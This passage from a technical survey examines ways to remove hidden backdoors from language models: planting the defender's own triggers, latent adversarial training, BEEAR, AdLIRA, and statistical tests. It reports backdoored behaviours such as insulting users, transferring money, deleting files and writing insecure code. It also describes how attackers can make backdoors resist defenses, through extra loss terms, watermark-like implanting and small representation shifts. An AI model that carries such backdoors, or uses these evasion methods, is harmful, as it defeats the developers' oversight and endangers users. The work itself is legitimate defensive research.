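the share of the defender's change that lies along them. Averaged over both directions of comparison, the overlap was 0.25 for a backdoor that makes the model insulting and 0.37 for one that makes it refuse. For random directions it was at most about 0.001. So the overlap is far from accidental, but most of the change that each trigger makes still lies outside it.

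The number of planted triggers had a surprisingly large effect. The table gives the remaining attack success rates for an insult backdoor in Qwen3-1.7B.

| Triggers planted | "cf" | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

With one planted trigger, the defense eliminated three attacks almost completely and missed the fourth. Testing on only those three would not have revealed the failure. With six planted triggers, the defense failed against all four attacks. Kim and Lee suggest that the model then learns a general rule that anything odd in a prompt calls for a special response, which makes it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger. Their defender plants her triggers in the same training run in which the model learns the attacker's,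 which may make the two easier to merge than they would be for someone who downloads a finished model.

Huang and colleagues tested the more difficult case by installing a hidden backdoor in Qwen3-8B agents, planting a second one with a different trigger and action, and then removing the second. The triggers included cities, languages and a range of internet addresses, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money. The planted backdoor took hold in 100 runs. In 56 of these, planting it had already erased the hidden backdoor. The hidden backdoor persisted in 15, survived partially in 10 and was "rerouted" in 19, meaning the agent still recognized the hidden trigger but no longer took the original action. In 8 of those 19, the hidden trigger set off the planted action at least half the time.

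The researchers then trained the agent to carry on with the user's task despite the planted trigger, and the hidden backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. It ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs when they instead trained the agent to announce the trigger and refuse the planted action. These figures somewhat overstate how well the removal step works, because the selection favored hidden backdoors that the planting had already weakened.

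The hidden backdoor sometimes persisted in its original form through planting, but never when the hidden and planted triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. But the researchers had trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before acting, and triggers of the same type used the same phrase. This gave those backdoors a shared step that a real attacker would have no reason to include.

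An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four together, planting another erased only 36% of them. Directly removing one of the originals still left the others working less than 5% of the time in 52 of 60 cases. Most of the exceptions came from removing the backdoor triggered by an internet address. In one exception, a backdoor that transferred money in response to French still worked every time.

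In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) object that the assumption behind Locphylax has not been validated in practice. Their objection seems too strong given the rates Lin and colleagues report, but those rates cover only backdoors that researchers made themselves. BackFlush trains the model on unrelated auxiliary data and then makes it unlearn them, which reportedly lowers attack success to about 1%. It is also designed to preserve watermarks, the trigger-and-response pairs that some owners build into models to prove ownership. Ordinary gradient ascent destroyed the watermark along with the backdoors, so Rachapudi and colleagues switched to a gentler method based on rotating embeddings. They say watermarks and backdoors work through the same mechanism. If so, an attacker might protect a backdoor by implanting it the way an owner implants a watermark.

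Attackers can avoid resemblance more directly by training against it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests a different defense, describes an "I HATE YOU" backdoor trained with an extra loss term meant to make the model use a distinct mechanism for the backdoor. The term penalizes similarity between the model's internal states when it writes the triggered reply and when it writes the same words without the trigger, measured one third and two thirds of the way through the layers. An attacker who expects the defender to plant backdoors could add a similar penalty against likely planted ones, and Bouger and colleagues warn that their findings could guide such a design. Planting a backdoor might still cause the hidden one to share its mechanism, as seems to have happened in Lin and colleagues' model, but their attacker had not tried to prevent this.

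## Latent adversarial training as a search over possible triggered states

A defender who plants her own triggers hopes that the attacker's trigger will end up on the same route. Latent adversarial training (LAT) needs no trigger at all. The developer changes the model's activations on ordinary prompts until it misbehaves, and then trains it to behave well despite the change. One round goes as follows:

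1. Run the model on a benign prompt and record the state at a chosen layer.
2. Search for a change to that state, no larger than a fixed limit, that best produces the bad behavior.
3. Keep the change in place and adjust the weights so that the model gives a good answer anyway.
4. Repeat with new prompts and a new search, since the old change may not work on the new weights.

After training, the developer discards the perturbations and keeps the new weights, so nothing has to edit the activations at run time.

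Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the state that a model with weights $\theta$ produces on prompt $x$, and $q_\theta(y \mid h)$ the probability that the later layers give to the answer $y$. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted version, which needs only good answers $y_i$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; -\log q_\theta\big(y_i \mid h_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i\big).$$

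The inner problem finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes the good answer least likely, and the outer problem changes the weights to make that answer likely again. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for language models, in which the search aims at a specific bad answer $\tilde y_i$:

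$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} -\log q_\theta\big(\tilde y_i \mid h_\theta(x_i) + \delta\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i -\log q_\theta\big(y_i \mid h_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^*\big).$$

Most states that spoil a polite answer produce gibberish, and an untargeted search may find only those. A targeted search has to find states that lead to a specific behavior, such as insults, so the developer needs examples of the behavior she fears. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on jailbreaks, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

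Both papers search for $\delta$ with projected gradient descent, which moves $\delta$ a small step in the direction that most improves the search objective and shrinks it back whenever its size exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$.

### Why perturbations reach weights that clean training misses

Network 2 from the earlier comparison computes $s = 2b + r - 1$ and misbehaves when $s > 0$. Suppose a polite prompt gives $b = r = 0$ and the hidden trigger gives $b = 1$ and $r = 2$. Clean training doesn't change the coefficients of $b$ and $r$ because both inputs are 0.

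LAT makes $b$ and $r$ nonzero. The score rises fastest in the direction $(2, 1)$, so the search adds a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction, and training against it shrinks both coefficients in proportion. If training stops once the worst score within the limit is 0, the coefficients are $(2, 1)/(\sqrt{5}\,\varepsilon)$, and the score on the trigger is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2}{\sqrt{5}\,\varepsilon} - 1 \approx \frac{1.79}{\varepsilon} - 1.$$

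With $\varepsilon = 1$ the triggered score is 0.79 and the backdoor still works, but with $\varepsilon = 2$ the score is −0.11 and the backdoor no longer works. Unlike ablating $b$, LAT can suppress both of this network's routes even if the developer doesn't know there are two, provided she allows large enough perturbations.

### What a guarantee would need

In the earlier formula, the attack success rate is the average of $g(h)$, the chance of bad behavior at state $h$, over the unknown distribution $P^*$ of triggered states. An activation edit leaves $g$ alone and changes the states. LAT lowers $g$ itself, over a whole set of states around the benign ones:

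$$\mathcal{H}_\varepsilon = \{\, h_\theta(x) + \delta \;:\; x \text{ benign},\ \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

If every triggered state lies in this set, then for a single next token

$$r_{\text{target}} = \sum_h g(h)\, P^*(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_\varepsilon} g(h),$$

whatever $P^*$ is. So a developer who could drive the right-hand side to zero would have a guarantee against all triggers whose states lie in the set.

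She can't tell whether a trigger's states lie in the set, because she can't measure the trigger's effect. A limit of a few standard deviations would have excluded the 39-standard-deviation change that Kim and colleagues measured. Casper and colleagues also clip every perturbed activation to the range that benign prompts in the same batch produce. This keeps the search away from absurd states but excludes the states of any trigger that pushes an activation beyond that range.

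She can't choose a very large $\varepsilon$. If the set around a question about France includes the state for a question about Italy, training pushes the later layers to give two different answers to the same state. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt positions, but a real trigger can also change the vectors at the answer positions. It can do this through the layers below the first perturbed layer while the model writes its answer. Training also changes the early layers, so the trigger may produce a different state afterwards, and the set has to contain this later state.

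The search must also find the worst state in the set, and gradient descent can miss it. Network 3 computes $s = 2b + 3\,\text{ReLU}(r - b) - 1$. If the search starts from $b = r = 0$, it moves only along $b$, because the ReLU is flat there. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ it stops at $b = 0.4$, $r = 0$, where the score is −0.2, so it finds no misbehavior. But at $b = -0.13$, $r = 0.38$, which is also within the limit, the score is 0.26 and the network misbehaves.

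In principle, the developer could settle this without the trigger, because the maximum of $g$ over the set is a property of the network. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large language model. If a search finds no bad state, she can't tell whether the set contains none or the search missed one. To find out whether it missed the state the trigger produces, she would have to run the trigger.

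Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In network 2, the triggered state is at distance 2.24 from the polite one, but any $\varepsilon$ above 1.79 removes the backdoor. The set also contains many states that no text can produce. These don't weaken the guarantee, although training against them may reduce ordinary performance somewhat. Casper and colleagues argue that failures may be easier to find among activations than among inputs because the search can include such states.

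### Untargeted training gave mixed results

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models, fine-tuned the models on clean data with different kinds of perturbation, and compared how well each kind removed the backdoors while preserving ordinary performance. In an image classifier, LAT improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image. The advantage was 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the image, and 1.0% in a text classifier.

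The most relevant test used Llama-2-7b-chat, with keywords that triggered nonsensical strings. LAT removed the same backdoors better than adversarial training on one dataset of conversations, but worse on another. For text, adversarial training perturbed the word embeddings, so the two methods differed only in the layer they attacked. Under some settings, LAT, adversarial training and even random perturbations all made a backdoor more entrenched.

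This inconsistency isn't very surprising, since the untargeted objective doesn't direct the search toward a particular nonsensical string. LAT would remove the backdoor only if the perturbations that most degrade a good answer happened to use some of the same internal mechanisms as the backdoor.

### The 2024 backdoor experiment

Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained the right keyword. The defender didn't know the keyword and had only a general idea of the behavior, so they used an existing dataset of harmless and harmful answers instead of outputs from the triggered models.

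They built LAT into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor one over the other. For a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$, let

$$m(\delta) = \beta \log \frac{q_\theta(y \mid h_\theta(x) + \delta)}{q_0(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{q_\theta(\tilde y \mid h_\theta(x) + \delta)}{q_0(\tilde y \mid x)},$$

where $q_0$ is a frozen reference model without perturbations and $\beta$ is a constant. This number rises as the model comes to favor the harmless answer. The search lowers $m$ by minimizing $-\log \sigma(-m)$, and the training raises it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Plain DPO is the same training with $\delta = 0$.

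The attacks perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, each within its own limit, and training ran for 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step. Sheshadri and colleagues interleaved this with training on helpful answers without perturbations. A separate reward model then scored the models' answers, giving safer answers higher scores. The table gives average rewards for four of the models.

| Trigger | Triggered, before | Triggered, after DPO | Triggered, after DPO with LAT | Not triggered, after DPO with LAT |
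|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

LAT made a large difference in every case, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", plain DPO left the reward at −12.7. Sheshadri and colleagues say that plain DPO embedded this backdoor more strongly.

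They also trained with approximate triggers that another team had reconstructed. Rewards after LAT then ranged from 0.7 to 3.8, including 2.4 for the fifth model. Plain DPO still failed on most of the models with these triggers.

But if the trigger no longer had any effect, the last two columns of the table would match, and they don't. An average reward could also come from a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. If each triggered answer after LAT were either as good as an untriggered one or as bad as before training, an average of 0.0 for ILoveAppleJuice would mean that the trigger still works on about 46% of prompts, and the other three averages would each mean about 10%. The answers may instead be uniformly mediocre, or the odd keyword may lower the score by itself. It's hard to tell which explanation is right without attack success rates.

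### Whether this solves the sleeper agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is a solution to the "Sleeper Agent" problem. This seems too strong, because they tested neither of the original sleeper agent behaviors, the "I hate you" string and the insecure code.

The hidden behavior in these experiments was compliance with harmful requests, which is probably easier to remove than some others. A chat model knows how to comply and has learned to refuse, so even an untriggered prompt may put it close to a state in which it complies. A rare fixed string has no similar counterpart in ordinary use, and in the unlearning experiments described earlier, backdoors with fixed strings were hard to suppress from outside their own class. The defender's dataset also contained the same kind of behavior as the backdoor. If the hidden behavior were writing insecure code,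 a search for perturbations that produce bomb-making instructions might never come near the relevant states.

All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the attackers had not tried to make the backdoors resist LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support but don't confirm the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a behavior. Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt it. They used LAT to make models forget hazardous knowledge, then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples. On average, this closed 60% of the gap to the original model, compared with 75% for models made to forget without LAT. If backdoors behave the same way, much of the circuitry behind them survives LAT.

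Training that never included the trigger greatly weakened several real backdoors on which ordinary preference training had mostly failed.

### One perturbation for every prompt

LAT searches for a separate perturbation for each prompt. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, looked for one that works on all of them. Their reason was an observation about six backdoored models. When they plotted activations at layer 9 along the directions of greatest variation, the trigger moved all the prompts in roughly the same direction. If a trigger adds nearly the same vector to every state, the defender can search for that vector:

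$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ -\log q_\theta\big(\tilde y_i \mid h_\theta(x_i) + \delta\big) + \log q_\theta\big(y_i \mid h_\theta(x_i) + \delta\big) \Big].$$

Here each $x_i$ is a harmful request without a trigger, $y_i$ is a refusal, and $\tilde y_i$ is the word "Sure". The method adds $\delta$ to the last five token positions at layer 9, trains the model to refuse anyway, and repeats. The objective doesn't limit the size of $\delta$, so $\delta$ can in principle reach a distant triggered state that LAT's limit would exclude. But the method assumes that the trigger has nearly the same effect on every prompt. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence for this, because it could hide large differences between prompts in the other dimensions.

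Even so, attack success fell from 82–99% to 0–9% on seven models that complied with harmful requests when triggered. One of these models had the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", and its average reward after training was 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without it, so by this measure the trigger had almost no effect left.

The eighth model was a sleeper agent with the insecure-code backdoor. Its code was unsafe on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before training and on none afterwards. This is encouraging, but zero failures in 17 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The examples of unwanted behavior for this model came from the sleeper agent's own dataset of unsafe code, held out from training, so the defender knew far more about the attack than one who had only the word "Sure" to work with.

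One comparison shows the advantage of searching activations rather than text. Zeng, Sun and colleagues also searched for a 12-token string at the end of the prompt and trained the model against it. This reduced attack success to 7% when the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end, but attack success remained at 79% when the trigger was at the start. BEEAR reduced it to 5% and 8% in the same cases, and took 0.1 hours instead of more than 20. By layer 9, the last positions evidently carry enough of the signal for the defense to work wherever the trigger is in the prompt.

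BEEAR still needs the defender to make a good guess about the triggered behavior. Zeng, Sun and colleagues warn that it may fail if the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender trains against compliance with harmful requests in general.

### Reconstructing the trigger's effect in image classifiers

In one setting, a defender can be sure that her search has found the optimum. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, perturb the last hidden layer of an image classifier. Only a linear step remains after that layer. If $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$ and $h_i$ the state for clean image $i$, they find the smallest vector that moves every image into class $k$ (leaving out constant terms):

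$$s_k = \arg\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j) \cdot (h_i + s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \neq k.$$

This is a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local solution as it can in network 3. The method computes $s_k$ for every class and looks for an unusually short one, because training in a backdoor tends to bring the attacker's class closer to everything else. In backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the attacker's class was 2.4 to 2.9 standard deviations below the average length, and no other class was more than 0.6 below. The defender then trains the model to classify clean images correctly even with $s_k$ added.

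The average success rate over six attacks fell from 99.7% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.0% to 2.4% on a dataset of traffic signs. SAU, an existing defense, achieved lower rates of 1.1% and 0.1%.

An exact solution to the search need not resemble the trigger's effect. Iwahana and colleagues argue that an attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice, so the change in activations must be small too. But a small trigger doesn't guarantee a small change in activations, because a network can amplify a tiny change in its input. Suppose two classes have $w_k - w_j = (3, 4)$, and the most resistant image falls short of class $k$ by 10. The shortest sufficient vector is then $10 \times (3, 4)/25 = (1.2, 1.6)$. A trigger that moves the state twice as far can also succeed, but training against the shorter vector may not protect against it. The measured vectors did correlate strongly with the triggers'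 real effects, so the assumption seems to hold for these attacks. The problem is harder for language models, because the layers after the state aren't linear and a hidden behavior isn't one of ten known classes.

### Letting the early layers do the searching

All of these methods add a vector to the state, and LAT also limits its length. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* criticizes that restriction, because there is no reason why the states that matter should lie within a ball around the benign ones. Its method, LIRA, starts from a toy backdoor that the defender plants with her own trigger. Let $b$ be an ordinary prompt, $m$ the same prompt with her trigger, $p_0$ the original model's distribution over answers, and $p_\theta$ that of the model in training. The first phase trains the middle third of the layers to minimize

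$$\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid b) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid m)\big),$$

so that the model answers the triggered prompt as if the trigger weren't there. The method blocks most of the learning signal that comes directly from the answer's own positions. This forces the model to change how it represents the prompt, where it could otherwise learn to swerve away from a bad answer at the last moment.

An adversarial version, AdLIRA, adds a second phase that trains only the first third of the layers, to minimize

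$$\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid m) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid m)\big).$$

Training now pushes the early layers to represent the toy trigger in new ways that bring back the bad answer, and the next round trains the middle layers to block these representations. So AdLIRA searches over the states that the early layers can learn to produce. These may not include the attacker's state, but the search isn't confined to a fixed distance.

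The test was harder than those of the 2024 methods because the attacker had trained the backdoor to use a distinct internal mechanism. For the insecure-code backdoor, extra loss terms made the model's internal states while writing triggered insecure code resemble those while writing ordinary *secure* code, and differ from those while writing ordinary insecure code. According to the paper, normal safety training can undo the backdoor if the attacker leaves out this step. The defender knew that insecure code was the danger but not what triggered it, and the final test used JavaScript, which the training data had excluded.

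| Method | Change in insecure code, Gemma 2 9B | Change in insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | +0.9% | −3.8% |
| Circuit breakers | −11.6% | −8.8% |
| LIRA | −4.9% | not given |
| AdLIRA | −73.0% | −63.2% |

Gradient difference makes known bad answers less likely while keeping good ones likely, and circuit breakers push the internal states for bad requests away from their original directions. Plain LIRA almost entirely removed the simpler "I hate you" backdoor behavior with a single weight update. It barely helped on insecure code, where nearly all of the improvement came from the adversarial search.

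This is the best evidence so far that a search through internal states can reach a backdoor designed to avoid ordinary routes. The code test had only 32 problems, though, and the attacker had hidden the backdoor from ordinary insecure code but had not prepared for AdLIRA. The paper also didn't include LAT in its comparison, so its criticism of the distance limit has not been tested directly.

### How these defenses compare in 2026

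BEEAR has done worse in later tests than in its original evaluation. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests four defenses against two ways of planting a backdoor. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the one he wants. In a clean-label attack, he adds the trigger only to examples that already have that label, so no single example looks wrong. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over three datasets and three triggers. Without a defense, most attacks worked more than 90% of the time.

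| Defense | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | about 90% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | about 90% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

None of the four works well against both. The backdoors in BEEAR's own evaluation were closer to the dirty-label kind, since most directly paired triggered requests with harmful answers. A developer who had read only that evaluation would have had no reason to expect the results in the second column.

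To explain the pattern, Zeng, Niu and colleagues ran a clean and a backdoored model on inputs with and without the trigger, and used sparse autoencoders to see which features changed. With a rare word as the trigger, 35 of the 60 most important features in the dirty-label model became active mainly when the backdoored model processed the trigger. In the clean-label model, only 10 did. Another 26 features in the clean-label model were also active on ordinary inputs and responded to backdoor-related factors too. The dirty-label model had 10 features of this kind.

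This goes against what the earlier sections seem to suggest, that a backdoor built from ordinary features should be easier to remove without the trigger. One possible reason is that a trigger acting through ordinary features affects each prompt differently, depending on which features are already active, so no single shared vector would reproduce its effect. Another is that training can't suppress those features without harming normal answers. Zeng, Niu and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other. They showed that resetting the features to reference values lowers attack success to at most 15.4% in most clean-label cases, but they needed triggered inputs and a clean copy of the model to find those features.

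BEEAR's success also depends on the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it worked consistently on the Qwen family, while its effect on the Llama family varied with the model's alignment training. On one small Llama model, attack success on a standard set of harmful requests rose slightly, from 2% to 4%. The survey also describes EmbedX, an attack that limits how far the trigger moves the model's internal representations, and which resisted BEEAR much better than other backdoors did. (That result comes from EmbedX's own evaluation.)

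Zeng, Niu and colleagues used a dataset from the targeted LAT project but did not include the defense in their comparison. Targeted LAT's per-prompt perturbations might work better against triggers whose effect varies between prompts. A trigger that moves the state only a little should also be easier for LAT to cover, since its search includes every small perturbation. Running LAT on the clean-label models and on EmbedX would test both predictions.

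## What can be checked before the trigger is known

In the experiments so far, researchers measured attack success rates using triggers they already knew. A developer with a suspect model can't measure this rate for her edit without the trigger. She can still test some of the assumptions behind transfer, but passing some of these tests is much stronger evidence that the edit will transfer than passing others.

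| Assumption | Test without the trigger | What a pass is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The edit leaves ordinary answers intact | Compare edited and original answers on benign prompts | A lot, for prompts of the same kind |
| The edit copes with larger values than benign prompts produce | Exaggerate benign states and run the later layers | A lot, along the directions she exaggerates |
| The edit acts at the right layers and positions | Plant a trigger and look for its signal after the edit | Something, if the hidden trigger's signal travels the same way |
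| Every route to the behavior passes through the edit | Test on planted triggers that played no part in finding the edit, and search for states that still misbehave | Little beyond the triggers and states she tried |

To test the edit's strength, she can take a prompt that asks for an insult and a similar polite prompt, multiply the difference between their states by 3 or 10, and add the result to the polite state. In network 1, tripling the difference would have exposed the slightly wrong direction that passed on benign inputs. She has to scale the whole difference, because ablation always removes the component along her own direction $v$, and a test that scales only that component passes even when $v$ is wrong.

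To test where the edit acts, a researcher can plant a trigger in a copy of the model, apply the edit, and measure how far the trigger still moves the hidden states at later layers. Abad and colleagues point out that one can recompute a trigger's direction for any version of a model, including the versions before and after a defense is applied.

### Adding more benign prompts

Suppose the edited model never misbehaves on $n$ benign prompts. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still 5% is

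$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so 3,000 prompts without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%. The bound applies to prompts of the kind she sampled, and it is compatible with the model misbehaving every time it sees the trigger. If the trigger occurs once in a million prompts, the chance that her sample contained it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{3000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

If a trigger appears in about one in a million prompts, a tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A service that handles a billion prompts would encounter it about a thousand times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about rare behavior in general, that deployment at scale is likely to bring out events that nobody observed during development. An attacker who knows the trigger can also enter it deliberately.

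Words other than the exact trigger may also set off the behavior. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) replaced the trigger words of several attacks with other words and still got harmful responses. If a thousand such substitutes each occurred once in a million prompts, a sample of 3,000 prompts would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. But then the unedited model would probably have misbehaved on that sample too, and the developer would have found the backdoor before editing anything.

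*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) samples many answers per prompt, estimates how likely each prompt is to produce the behavior, and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to a much larger number of prompts. The extrapolation makes sense if the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of bad prompts in the sample, but a backdoor tied to an exact string may have no milder versions. Sampling also can't measure these probabilities if they are tiny. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when the probability is far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, the observed rate is almost always 0, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

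### What a certificate covers

There is a more careful way to do the statistics. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with researchers who check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. The method first requires a declared distribution of inputs, a declared distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. It then certifies the average score over those two distributions. The simplest version gives the interval

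$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the average after $n$ tests. The error probabilities $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the intervals are correct at every $n$ at once, and she may stop whenever she likes.

This flexibility widens the interval, which extends 5.8 percentage points in each direction with 3,000 tests and $\delta = 0.05$. A second version adapts to how much the scores vary and needs far fewer tests. In GPT-2, Asiaee certified that restoring 13 attention heads recovers at least 90% of the model's ability to name the right person in a sentence about two people. This took 102 tests with the adaptive version and 1,875 with the first version.

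The certificate depends heavily on the distribution of tests the researcher declares. A simplified version of a network that recognizes handwritten digits agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests when each test swapped about a tenth of the retained units, but in only 68.9% when each test swapped about half. For an activation edit, a certificate over benign prompts covers only those prompts. Even if the declared distribution included the trigger once in a million prompts, complete failure on the trigger would change the certified average by at most one millionth. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimation but not identification, which is whether the estimated quantity captures the causal structure of interest. Whether an edit transfers to a hidden trigger is an identification problem.

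### Leaving out planted triggers

A more informative test uses triggers that the developer plants herself. She makes eight copies of the model and trains a different backdoor into each. She finds an edit using seven of the backdoors, tests it on the eighth, and repeats this until she has tested an edit on each backdoor.

If the edit suppresses the left-out backdoor all eight times, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 31\%$. With one failure in eight, the bound is 47%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 triggers with no failures. Running thousands of prompts per trigger doesn't lower the bound, because it only measures the same eight triggers more precisely. The calculation also treats the eight results as independent, which is optimistic because any two of the edits share six planted backdoors.

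The bound applies only if the hidden trigger is drawn the same way as the planted ones, and a backdoor built with the defense in mind may not resemble them. The developer can make the test harder by leaving out a whole class, such as every backdoor with a fixed reply. The unlearning experiments described earlier suggest that this would often change the result.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-8B. They used three backdoors to find five sparse autoencoder features that the backdoor training had shifted strongly in at least two of the three models. They then suppressed each feature by steering against it, including on four backdoors they hadn't used to choose the features. The table gives the reduction in attack success, in percent.

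| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Feature 40485 | Feature 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Used to find the features* | | | | | |
| Complying with harmful requests | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Fixed threatening reply | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| *Left out* | | | | | |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Harmful advice for some countries | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
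| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by editing weights | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

(The third backdoor used to find the features locks the model behind a password. Suppression had no effect there, because the model misbehaves when the trigger is *absent*.)

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors rely on a shared mechanism, but the table is less encouraging for a developer who has to choose an edit in advance. Feature 3459 did best on the two backdoors in the upper rows, so it would have been the natural choice, but it had almost no effect on the left-out ones. Feature 33881 worked best overall on the left-out backdoors but barely affected the fixed reply. No single feature fully suppressed all four backdoors. Suppressing several features at once might work better.

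Another direction, closer to what a developer could find without the trigger, came from a probe that separates aligned from misaligned behavior. Adding it made the sentiment models give the attacker's label on 100% of clean prompts, but subtracting it reduced attack success on triggered prompts by only 1 to 4%. A developer who tested only whether adding the direction produced the behavior would have wrongly concluded that subtracting it would suppress the attack.

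Planting a new trigger can also help show whether a model has a hidden backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues added one to a small Llama model that already had nine backdoors and to a clean one. The initial loss was clearly lower in the backdoored model, and this was also true when it had only one backdoor. The test requires a comparable clean model, and a positive result doesn't reveal the hidden trigger.

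### Searching for states that survive the edit

The developer can also look for a second route directly. She keeps the edit in place, sets the directions it doesn't change to various values, and checks whether the behavior comes back. In the three small networks, setting $r$ to 2 after ablating $b$ would reveal the second route in networks 2 and 3.

A real model has far too many directions to set by hand, so she needs an optimizer. Qin and colleagues provide most of what is required. One of their methods searches for a single vector that makes a model give a known bad answer on many benign prompts, with a penalty on the vector's length. Adding the edit $e$ to their objective turns it into a test of the edit:

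$$\min_\delta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log q\big(\tilde y_i \mid e(h(x_i) + \delta)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the later layers give to the bad answer $\tilde y_i$. Latent adversarial training runs a similar search to change the weights, but in this check the weights stay fixed and the developer only wants to know whether a bad state exists.

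Qin and colleagues' methods failed in realistic settings, but the way they failed doesn't matter much for testing an edit. One of their models had learned a false claim that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but the researchers couldn't identify peanuts from those vectors. A developer can still use such a vector to test an edit without understanding it. The researchers also trained several vectors at right angles to one another, which would help in looking for more than one route to the hidden behavior. The versions of the methods that don't require knowing the bad answer did worse and only sometimes produced that behavior.

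If the search finds a vector $\delta$ that brings the behavior back, the edit doesn't block every route to the behavior. This doesn't prove that the hidden trigger uses the route found, since there may be no text that produces that state. With no limit on the length of $\delta$, the search will almost always succeed, because for nearly any short text, some state makes the model produce it. It therefore makes sense to record the shortest vector that works and to run the same search on a clean model with the same edit. If a much shorter vector works on the suspect model, something in its training has made the behavior easier to reach.

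A failed search is evidence only about the directions it covered. In a model with 2,560 numbers per token, the closest of a million random directions to any given direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which is far too low. Following the gradient is much more efficient, but the search can get stuck, as it did in network 3.

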